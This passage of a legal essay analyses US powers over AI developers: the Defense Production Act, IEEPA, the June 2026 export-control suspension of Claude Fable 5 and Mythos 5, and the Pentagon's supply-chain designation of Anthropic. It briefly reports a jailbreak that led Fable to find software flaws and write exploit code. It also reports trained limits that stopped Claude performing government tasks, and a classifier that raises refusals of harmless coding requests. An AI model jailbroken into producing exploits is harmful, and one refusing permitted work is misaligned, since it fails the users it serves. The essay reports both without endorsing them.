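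Anthropic could also rely on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people express views they reject. In training a model, Anthropic chooses what it will and will not say. If those choices are editorial, an order to remove the model's objections to mass surveillance would force Anthropic to express something it opposes. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognized that some algorithmic curation of social media is protected expression, but several justices questioned how far that protection extends.

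The government would reply that it wanted a working tool, not a statement from Anthropic. Analysts using Claude on a classified network would be unlikely to mistake its answers for Anthropic's opinions, and the public would never see them. The compelled-speech argument is therefore uncertain even against an order to retrain the model. It is weaker still against an order to remove contract terms, because those terms control what customers do with the model, not what it says.

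A ruling for the government would also have been hard to enforce. A court can order a company to retrain a model, but it cannot easily tell whether a disappointing result is due to the company's reluctance or to a hard technical problem, and engineers who objected could resign.

### What *Youngstown* adds

If Title I did not cover one of these demands, the president might still claim the power to make it as commander in chief. The main obstacle is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the Supreme Court ruled six to three against President Harry Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills. Truman had ordered the seizure to prevent a strike that he said would endanger troops in Korea. The court held that the president could not seize the mills without authorization from Congress or the Constitution.

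At the time of that case, the DPA contained a procedure for taking property, but the government had not followed it and told the court that the procedure was too "cumbersome". Congress let the act's requisition powers lapse in 1953. Title I therefore gives the president no right to seize a developer's data centers or model weights, even if the developer refuses an order.

Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion has been more influential than the opinion of the court. Jackson wrote that presidential power is greatest when Congress has authorized an action and weakest when the action conflicts with Congress's will. By that test, *Youngstown* does not help a company that receives an ordinary rated order, because Congress has authorized such orders. It would help much more against forced retraining. If a court found that the DPA did not cover the demand, the government could not rely on military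 necessity alone, an argument that failed to save Truman's order even during a war.

### Expiry and renewal

The compulsion powers last only as long as Congress renews them. Almost all of Title I, the subsidies in Title III, and most of Title VII, including the power to demand information, expire on the date set in section 717. A few sections are permanent, including the liability shield in section 707, the voluntary agreements in section 708, and section 721, the legal basis for CFIUS. After a lapse, the government could still block a foreign takeover of an AI developer but could not place a new rated order with one under the DPA.

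Congress has renewed parts of the act at least 53 times since 1950, according to the Congressional Research Service. It has let the act lapse at least twice in the past 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and in October and November 2025. The earlier lapse covered the whole of the Gulf War. President George H. W. Bush instead used the Selective Service Act, which lets the president place priority orders for the armed forces and take over the plant of a company that refuses. That law covers "articles or materials" for the military's exclusive use, so it is a doubtful basis for demanding access to an AI model that a company also sells to the public.

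Trump signed the latest extension on September 2, 2026, as part of a stopgap funding law, as the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026) records. The act was therefore still in force on October 22, when he invoked it to expand petroleum capacity. He used Title III's purchasing and financing powers, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity* (2026), and did not compel any company to supply anything. Unless Congress extends the power to compel again, it will lapse on December 11.

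The House bill H.R. 7688 would end this run of short extensions and change several of the act's rules. The table compares current law with the version that a House committee approved in April, the U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

| Subject | Current act | H.R. 7688 |
|---|---|---|
| Test for Title I orders | "Necessary or appropriate" for national defense | "Necessary" for national defense |
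| Control of a material's general distribution in the civilian market | Findings on scarcity and defense needs | The same findings, plus a declared emergency or disaster, with a limit of one year and a possible 180-day extension |
| Maximum fine for violating Title I | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Government shareholdings acquired under the act | No stated limit | Less than 15% of a company |
| Expiry | December 11, 2026 | September 30, 2031 |

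The Congressional Research Service reads the emergency requirement as a limit on Title I generally. The bill's text appears narrower, because it adds the requirement to the subsection on general distribution in the civilian market. On that reading, the Pentagon could still send an AI developer a rated order without a declared emergency. Even where the requirement applied, it might not be much of an obstacle, since presidents can declare emergencies themselves.

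Removing "or appropriate" could matter more to a company in Anthropic's position. The government would have to defend an order as necessary, which is hard if a competitor is willing to supply a similar model without restrictions. A challenge would be easier to argue, but it would still not be easy to win because courts usually defer to presidents on such judgments.

The bill would also let agencies waive or revise "relevant regulations" to speed up purchases of critical technologies, but it does not define which regulations are relevant. If they include 15 C.F.R. 700.13, agencies could waive a developer's grounds for refusing an order.

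The bill would also affect government shareholdings. The Pentagon has already used the act to acquire shares in the mining company MP Materials. The bill's 15% limit applies to the size of the holding, so it would not rule out a veto share with little or no economic value. But within ten days of an equity investment, the government would have to send two congressional committees the documents describing any governance rights. As of mid-August, the bill had no companion in the Senate.

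### What Title I cannot reach

Suppose officials fear that a new model could help someone build a biological weapon, and they want to stop the developer from supplying it to anyone. A rated order cannot do that, because it only determines which customers the company must serve first.

The allocation power comes closer to letting the government block a release. Under its rules, the Commerce Department can issue a directive ordering a company to stop or reduce production of an item, and the act's definition of national defense includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. An administration could argue that keeping a model with strong hacking abilities off the market serves national defense. It could also set aside so much of a developer's computing capacity for the military that a public release became impractical.

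Both approaches would be vulnerable in court. The president can control civilian distribution of a material only after finding that it is scarce and that the government cannot otherwise meet its defense needs. A model's danger is not evidence for either finding. If officials avoided those findings by calling the model a service, they would be claiming the power to take any service off the market whenever the president thought it appropriate. Congress has not clearly granted that power. A set-aside that the military did not need would also look like a pretext.

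Title I covers contracts, materials, services and facilities, but it gives the president no say over who owns a developer, who sits on its board or where it has its headquarters. If two American AI developers agreed to merge, the government could challenge the deal under antitrust law by showing harm to competition, but it could not use Title I to block the merger on the grounds that the combined company would be less careful about safety.

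## Emergency economic powers and export controls as a block on model access

Title I of the DPA is a poor tool for keeping a dangerous model off the market. An export control had that effect in June 2026, when the Commerce Department told Anthropic to obtain a license before letting foreigners use its two newest models. Within hours, the company switched them off for everyone. The president can use IEEPA to restrict an American company's dealings with foreigners in much the same way, but has to meet more conditions first.

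### How IEEPA works

To use IEEPA, the president must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy that comes mainly from abroad. The president's next steps can include investigating, regulating, blocking and prohibiting transactions involving property in which a foreign country or foreign national has any interest, as Chief Justice John Roberts wrote in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). Anyone who willfully violates an IEEPA order faces up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, far more than under the DPA.

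Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, an emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. To renew it, the president only has to publish a notice and send a message to Congress. Presidents have been renewing the emergency Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 for more than four decades. Congress can end an emergency with a joint resolution, but the president can veto the resolution, so opponents usually need two-thirds of both houses.

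A president acting against an AI developer might try to rely on an existing emergency. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers Executive Order 13873, which declared an emergency over foreign adversaries' ability to exploit weaknesses in American communications technology. The order would be an awkward basis for limiting access to an American model because Trump issued it in 2019 to control imports. It also requires agencies to decide which countries or persons are adversaries, so it would not easily support a ban on access by all foreigners.

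The president could still use IEEPA to do serious damage to a developer's foreign business. The president could forbid the developer to serve customers in a hostile country, as the Treasury Department's sanctions on Russia already do for some cloud-based services. The president could also freeze a foreign investor's shares, which would prevent the investor from selling them or collecting dividends, and forbid the developer to take more of that investor's money. Biden's 2023 order on AI also invoked IEEPA to seek a rule requiring cloud companies to report foreign clients that trained large models on their machines.

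The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) applies only when a foreign interest is involved, so it offers no obvious way to stop an American company from selling model access to American customers. Government lawyers could argue that the company's foreign shareholders have an interest in everything it owns. But most large listed companies have foreign shareholders, so a court that accepted this argument would turn a law about foreign threats into a general power over American business. Even when property is foreign-owned, IEEPA lets the president freeze it but allows confiscation only during armed hostilities or after an attack on the United States.

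Congress has also barred presidents from using IEEPA to restrict trade in "informational materials", such as books and films. In 2020 two federal judges relied on this exception to block Trump's restrictions on the video app TikTok. A developer could argue that a model's answers are informational materials too. The government's best reply is that the Treasury applies the exception only to material that already exists, and a model writes each answer on request.

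### What the tariff ruling changed

On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that IEEPA does not let the president impose tariffs. Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, then taxed imports from nearly every country.

The six justices in the majority agreed that IEEPA's power to "regulate" imports does not include the power to tax them. The statute does not mention tariffs or duties, and Congress has used explicit words whenever it delegated the power to impose them. The statute also applies "regulate" to exports, which the Constitution forbids the government to tax, so part of IEEPA would be unconstitutional if the word included taxing.

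Roberts also relied on the major questions doctrine and rejected any exception to it for emergency statutes, but only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined that part of the opinion. Justices Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought ordinary interpretation was enough. Because that part lacked a majority, a developer fighting an IEEPA order could cite it as an argument but not as binding precedent.

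After this ruling, a president probably could not use IEEPA to impose a levy on a developer's foreign subscriptions, but the statute's blocking powers are intact. The majority described IEEPA's verbs as ways of sanctioning foreign actors or controlling Americans engaged in foreign commerce, and an order to stop serving customers in China would easily fit that description.

### Export controls need no emergency

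Export controls reach much of the same foreign business under a standing law, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. An older export law lapsed in 2001, and for the next 17 years presidents kept the controls in force under IEEPA by renewing an emergency every year.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the Export Administration Regulations, which cover software and technology as well as physical goods. BIS can change them without first inviting public comment, as it noted in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026).

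Under the regulations, sharing technology within the United States can count as an export. If a company in California gives controlled technology to an Indian engineer on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to India. Lawyers call it a deemed export. The rule does not apply to citizens or permanent residents, but it matters a great deal to AI developers because they recruit researchers from all over the world.

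BIS can also require a single company to get a license for a particular export by sending it an "is informed" letter. The requirement takes effect at once. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Those letters usually concerned specific customers, and public rules often followed.

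Until 2026 the government had applied export controls to AI almost entirely through chips. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licenses to export the weights of the most advanced models, but in May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would rescind the rule, and nobody enforced it.

### The directive of June 12

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. The two share one model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic made Fable available to the public with strong safeguards against misuse. It gave Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

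Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a jailbreak, or a way around some of Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one.

The two sides disagree about what happened next. According to David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Sacks compared the jailbreak to making a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that officials gave the company only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak that exposed minor, already known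 flaws.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a license before Anthropic exported either model or gave any foreign person access to it. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The Miami Herald reported that the letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern.

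In principle, Americans could have kept using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. An account might show that someone was connecting from Texas, but not whether that person was a citizen, a permanent resident or a visitor. Many businesses had also built Fable into their own software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned them that a foreign employee could reach the model indirectly, through a coding tool or an automated workflow. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for everyone that evening and left its older models running.

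### Eighteen days of negotiation

Talks on June 15 ended without a deal, according to The Deep Dive's *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution*. On June 18, two Democratic and two Republican House members asked Commerce to explain its legal authority, technical evaluations and review process. On June 23, an Anthropic customer sued.

Lutnick partly relented on June 26. In a second letter, he allowed certain "trusted partners" and their foreign employees to use Mythos, and exempted Anthropic's own foreign staff from the license requirement for that model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the letter did not address Fable. For four more days, the general public therefore still could not use Fable, which had stronger safeguards, while selected organizations could use Mythos, which had fewer.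 That makes sense if officials trusted the organizations more than the safeguards.

Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers for signs of misuse. The company says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. It also causes Fable to refuse more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, and to pass them to an older model.

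On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable the next day. Lutnick based the withdrawal on BIS's evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. DW, citing the letter seen by Reuters, reported that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to proactively look for and address security problems.

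In its own announcement, Anthropic promised to give the government early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials could test both before a broad release. It also promised to report serious jailbreaks quickly, share intelligence on attackers before publishing it, set aside staff and computing power for joint research, and work with the government and other developers on a voluntary security standard for the industry.

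It is hard to tell how much of this the government won through the directive. Anthropic had worked with federal testers for almost two years, and it described the commitments as a mix of existing work and new proposals. The new classifier is the clearest concession, since Anthropic built it to stop a technique it considered minor.

### Speed against process

The argument for acting quickly is that a cyberattack can do its damage before ordinary rulemaking begins. Anthropic had made Fable available to hundreds of millions of people, and had itself described the underlying model as too dangerous to release broadly. If the jailbreak did unlock the abilities of Mythos, attackers who learned of it on a Friday could have broken into computer systems over the weekend. Officials also had reason to keep the details from the public, because explaining the jailbreak could have taught others to use it.

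The strength of this argument depends on how dangerous the jailbreak was, and most of the public evidence favors Anthropic. The company tested the Amazon prompts on other models and found that several weaker ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could reproduce the one exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models, and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. The directive therefore could not have kept this ability from China. Anthropic has a stake in the results, but outside researchers with access to the report could repeat the tests. The government has published no evaluation of its own.

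Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the decision before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he denied that a phone call had prompted it and said the government had independently assessed the risk. Asked whether BIS had done the assessment, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. By Anthropic's account, CAISI's researchers later tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, it is unclear which finding justified an emergency shutdown.

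Kessler also confirmed that the letter had not gone through interagency review. When a company applies for an export license, the State, Defense and Energy departments normally take part in the decision, but BIS does not need their approval to send an "is informed" letter. BIS therefore faces fewer checks when it imposes a license requirement than when it grants a license.

Critics also asked why the government had singled out one company. Rozenshtein notes that officials reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable abilities. The administration was already fighting Anthropic over the military's use of Claude, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the directive. None of this proves that the government meant to punish the company, and the Amazon report gave it a real reason to look at Fable. But a published standard would have let outsiders check whether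 officials were treating Anthropic like its competitors.

The directive was also a poor fit for the danger, because it covered only foreigners and an American criminal could use a jailbreak just as easily. It applied to British and Canadian users who posed no special threat, and it could have locked out employees whom Anthropic needed to repair the safeguards. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), contrasted the directive with the administration's willingness to sell advanced chips to China.

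Anthropic already supported a statutory power to block releases, but it wanted a fair and transparent process "grounded in technical facts". Such a process could still be fast. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing from the other side, but the order normally expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it. A similar rule would let officials suspend a model first but require them to prove their case soon afterward. The directive against Anthropic had no end date and lasted 18 days.

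The need to keep details of the flaw from the public also does not explain keeping them from Anthropic. Only Anthropic could repair Fable, so officials had strong reason to send it a full written account of the flaw along with the order.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Fable's users send requests to a computer that Anthropic controls and get answers back, but they never receive the model itself. The main legal question is whether anything in that exchange counts as an export. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government could try to control, and controlling each would affect different people.

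| What the government controls | Who needs licensed access | Main legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign employees who work with them directly | Ordinary users never receive the weights |
| Particular outputs, such as attack code | Foreign users who could obtain those outputs | Most outputs are harmless, and Lutnick's letter covered whole models |
| Any use of the running model | Every foreign user | BIS has long treated remote use of software as something other than an export |

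The government's case is strongest for controlling the model's weights. Anyone who copies them can run the model without Anthropic, so giving them to a foreign engineer looks much like giving away a secret design. But a control that covered only the weights would not have taken Fable offline.

Export controls on a model's outputs would cover some users. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and some model outputs could meet that definition. If Fable gave a foreign user working instructions for a controlled cyber weapon, the government could plausibly call the answer an export. A recipe or a contract summary would be much harder to classify that way. To justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to separate the dangerous answers from the rest.

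Lutnick's letter went further and treated access itself as the export, which is the weakest of the three positions. BIS had issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives neither the source code nor the underlying technology. Mayer Brown notes that companies have widely relied on these opinions and that BIS still had them on its website. In a 2016 rule, BIS also explained that potential access to technology is not a release of it.

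Commerce could answer that repeated access to a model can give away the technology behind it. Through distillation, a competitor sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this. The *Harvard Law Review* essay offers ordinary software as a counterexample. An engineer can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, but the regulations still exclude that version from the deemed-export rule. If the possibility of laborious reconstruction does not make sharing software a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a model one.

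In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. Anthropic's defenders can argue that BIS would not need a new law if it already had this power. The bill helps their case but does not settle it, since legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power an agency may already have.

The provisions Lutnick cited cause further problems. One is a regulation that lets BIS require a license when an export might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. A model that finds software flaws would interest those services, but that does not explain a ban covering a hospital in Norway. The other is section 4817 of the 2018 act, which authorizes interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told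 the Miami Herald that Commerce had never used it before. The section expressly allows Commerce to impose these controls by informing a company that it needs a license, which supports the form of Lutnick's letter. But it also sets up an interagency process, with public comment, for identifying the technologies it covers, and a challenger could argue that Commerce skipped that step.

Anthropic might also have defended itself under an exception for published software. Harvard Law Review calls this defense plausible because so many people already had access to Fable. But it would have been risky. If Anthropic had claimed that it published Fable by letting people use it online, it would have come close to conceding that users receive the model when they use it, which Commerce needed to prove.

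Based on these arguments, Commerce could probably defend a control on weights and perhaps a narrow control on dangerous outputs, but it would probably struggle to defend a ban on all foreign use.

### What a court could review

The government's export controls can be hard to challenge in court even when their legal basis is weak. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law under which companies usually sue federal agencies. A company therefore cannot simply ask a judge to decide whether BIS acted unreasonably or ignored evidence. It can still argue that BIS entirely exceeded the powers Congress gave it, but the Supreme Court in 2025 compared such claims to a Hail Mary pass, a desperate long throw in American football.

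A constitutional claim has better prospects. In August 2026 a federal judge struck down a separate national security measure against Anthropic, the Pentagon's supply-chain risk designation, because it violated the company's constitutional rights, as Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported. A developer might win on similar grounds if it could show that officials had used an export control to punish it. But evidence of their motives is harder to get when an outside security report gave them an independent reason to act.

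Legion LegalTech, the Anthropic customer that sued the US government in June, is an American legal technology company with employees in Canada. It argued that the directive exceeded the government's statutory powers, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also cited IEEPA's exception for informational materials. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which left no order for the court to cancel, so the case produced no ruling on whether access to a hosted model is an export.

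Anthropic also had a commercial reason to negotiate, whatever it thought of the law. Fortune (2026) observed that open hostility with the administration and the risk of the government turning off its models again could both hinder Anthropic's planned share offering. A lawsuit would have kept both problems in front of investors for months, so Anthropic's compliance is not evidence that the directive was legal.

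### What the government has done since July

Commerce does not appear to have publicly imposed a license requirement on another AI model since then. Its main new measure, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), targets Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries' data centers. Under the rule, which took effect on November 19, an exporter needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center if it knows the center will provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold, which is equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

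BIS attached this requirement to the shipment of the chips, which are plainly exports, and to what the buyer will do with them, so it did not need to claim that renting computing power over the internet is itself an export. This method depends on the chips having to travel to the data center, so it would not work for a model that stays on American servers while serving foreign users.

The November rule also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule and removed the export classification it had created for model weights. To control an advanced model now, Commerce will have to send another letter or write a new rule. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use a temporary classification for newly controlled items and publish technical thresholds in it. All developers could then see in advance which models the government was worried about.

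Some members of Congress would prefer a new statute. In July, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). Lieu had signed the June letter asking Commerce to explain itself. The bill would give Homeland Security a shutdown power that does not depend on there being a foreign user, so officials would no longer have to present a safety decision as an export matter.

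### A veto on release without a share

For 18 days in June, the public could not use Fable without the consent of the government, which owned no part of Anthropic. Officials consented after the company changed its safeguards and made promises about future models. In practice, the government vetoed the release three days after it happened.

The directive may also have affected later releases. OpenAI announced its limited release of GPT-5.6 on June 26, the day of Lutnick's second letter, and shared the names of the first users with the government. In July a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer come forward under a voluntary system. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution.

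The power still has gaps, and a developer could widen one by checking its customers' citizenship or residence. The directive shut out Americans only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners. A company with such checks could keep serving Americans after receiving the same letter. The checks would be expensive and unpopular, and business customers would have to apply them to their own staff, but a developer that feared another shutdown might think them worthwhile. Under a license requirement, it would then lose foreign revenue and the work of its foreign employees but keep access to the American market.

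An export control would do even less against a model that a developer kept for its own use. Suppose a company trained a powerful system and let only American staff use it to design the next one. No foreigner would have access, so BIS would have nothing to license, even if officials considered this use more dangerous than a public release. BIS also could not easily recall a model once its developer had published the weights, because published software generally falls outside the regulations and people around the world would have copies.

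Export controls, like Title I, do not cover most of the corporate decisions on a typical veto list, though BIS could restrict the transfer of technology to a foreign buyer.

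## Government buying power and the exclusion of a supplier

The government can also put pressure on a developer as a customer, without first finding a shortage, an emergency or a foreign user. It can insist on contract terms and take its business elsewhere if the developer refuses them, as any large buyer can. It can also exclude the developer as a supplier, a power most buyers lack, so that other contractors have to drop it from their government work. The Pentagon used all three kinds of pressure on Anthropic in early 2026.

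### Setting the terms

Hegseth's memorandum of January 9, 2026, required every Pentagon contract for AI services to include "any lawful use" terms. A developer that signs such a contract gives up its usage restrictions. The fullest public account of the dispute that followed is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin decided one of Anthropic's two lawsuits.

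Hegseth needed no new legal authority for his memorandum. Since *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* (1940), the Supreme Court has given the government broad freedom to decide whom it buys from and on what terms. A standard clause applies to every developer that wants military business, but only to what it sells the military.

The Pentagon had been asking Anthropic for such terms since the fall of 2025, and Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions. Its military usage policy already allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. Amodei defended the two remaining bans. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in mass surveillance. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

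The Pentagon had other suppliers. Hegseth told Anthropic on February 24 that many vendors had never raised its concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over the department. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon around the time the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed in a leaked internal memo as "safety theater". Amodei was criticizing a competitor, but the reported safety layer suggests that a developer could accept the Pentagon's terms and keep some technical safeguards. Each developer that signed made it easier for the Pentagon to do without one that refused.

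### Cutting off the business

Anthropic rejected Hegseth's ultimatum on February 26. In a Truth Social post the next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using the company's technology. Agencies that relied on it, such as the Pentagon, had six months to phase it out. Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help during that period.

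Agencies reacted within hours or days, according to Lin's order. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, suspended Anthropic's models on its AI platform. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude, and State Department staff were told "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The Treasury and the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees mortgage companies, also stopped using Claude. Few of these agencies had any connection to autonomous weapons.

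An agency can normally stop buying from a supplier without showing that the supplier is dangerous. Federal contracts usually let the government end the work for its own convenience. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in its second lawsuit, concedes that the Pentagon may choose its contractors and negotiate its own terms. The main limit is the First Amendment. In 1996 the Supreme Court held that it restricts the government's power to punish contractors for speaking on public matters, but that judges must weigh a contractor's speech against the government's interests as a customer.

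### Making other companies drop a supplier

A little over an hour after Trump's post, Hegseth announced on X that the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Amazon and Google both sell cloud services to the Pentagon, and each owned at least a tenth of Anthropic. Read literally, the ban would have forced them to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed such a broad ban.

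The formal designation of March 3 was narrower. It rested on two laws, 10 U.S.C. 3252 and 41 U.S.C. 4713, which let officials keep a supplier out of certain government technology, including when another contractor would supply that technology. Neither law lets the Pentagon stop a contractor from using Claude in unrelated commercial work. The federal appeals court's decision in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Cir. 2026) sets out the requirements of section 4713, and Lin's order sets out those of section 3252.

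| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| What it protects | Pentagon systems used for national security | Information technology that federal agencies buy |
| The risk | An "adversary" may sabotage, maliciously alter or otherwise "subvert" a system | "Any person" may sabotage, maliciously alter or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
| Required findings | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same |
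| Notice | Congressional committees, with a discussion of the less intrusive measures considered | The supplier, who may respond before the decision unless the matter is urgent, and congressional committees |
| Reviewing court | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, on a petition filed within 60 days |

The Pentagon justified the designation in a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic. It was dated March 2, one business day after Hegseth's post. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of a military operation, and that the Pentagon would be relying on a "black box controlled by a hostile party". The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

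Michael was still negotiating on March 4, the day after the designation, when he sent Amodei a draft contract with the message "I think we are very close here". This makes it hard to believe that he thought Anthropic was likely to sabotage its own product, and it suggests that the Pentagon might have lifted the exclusion if Anthropic had signed.

### Two courts and two provisional answers

Because different courts review the two statutes, Anthropic sued in San Francisco and petitioned the D.C. Circuit on the same day, March 9. On March 26, Lin issued a preliminary injunction that suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the section 3252 designation, but left the Pentagon free to replace Claude by ordinary lawful means. The government appealed on April 2 but did not seek an emergency stay of the injunction, and the two sides later agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit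 ruled.

On April 8 a three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but called this "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". They gave more weight to the danger of judges managing how the military obtained AI during an active conflict, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported.

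After the two decisions, Anthropic could keep working with civilian agencies but not with the Pentagon, and defense contractors could use Claude for anything except their Pentagon work, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Because Hegseth had cited two statutes, he could lose in one court and still keep Claude out of military systems.

When the D.C. Circuit heard the case on May 19, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao suggested that an unpredictable model from a supplier the military did not trust might be enough of a risk to justify the designation. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, called the designation "a spectacular overreach". According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), a government lawyer argued that Anthropic wanted "an operational veto" and might have built restrictions into Claude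 that officials did not know about. Anthropic's lawyer answered that the Pentagon could decline to buy a model that did not meet its needs.

Anthropic had also asked the Pentagon to reverse the designation. The Pentagon refused in early June, according to Miller (2026) in *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*.

### The finding of retaliation

In her final ruling in the San Francisco case on August 27, Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. Hegseth had complained in his post of "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael had written in his memorandum that Anthropic's risk level had risen partly because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

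The government replied that it would have acted the same if Anthropic had refused the contract terms privately. Lin was not persuaded, because the Pentagon had worked under Anthropic's restrictions for years and had given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month review. The California court found no mention of a supply-chain risk in the record before the dispute became public.

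Lin also found that Michael had misunderstood the technology. Anthropic cannot see the military's prompts, and it cannot change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The Pentagon tests any replacement Anthropic supplies before approving it. The government did not dispute this. It argued instead that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version, but conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other model whose inner workings are opaque. Lin held that the lack of notice before the designation violated Anthropic's right to due process, because with notice the company could have corrected Michael's mistake.

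The designation also failed under section 3252. Lin read "adversary" and "subvert" as meaning covert attacks, not a supplier openly insisting on a contract term. Hegseth had also stated that no less intrusive measure was available, but he had not explained to Congress what he had considered. The required risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating against Anthropic.

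Lin rejected one significant claim by Anthropic, that Trump's order to the agencies exceeded the president's constitutional powers, because the company had not shown that he clearly lacked such authority. A president could therefore try a similar order with a better stated reason and no attack on the company's views. Axios reported that the government was expected to appeal.

### The D.C. Circuit upholds the exclusion

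On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 designation by two votes to one. Katsas, writing for himself and Rao, accepted that Anthropic's restrictions gave the Pentagon good reason to worry. Anthropic trains some limits into Claude, and these had more than once stopped the model from performing tasks for government users. A recent dispute over Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would work as needed.

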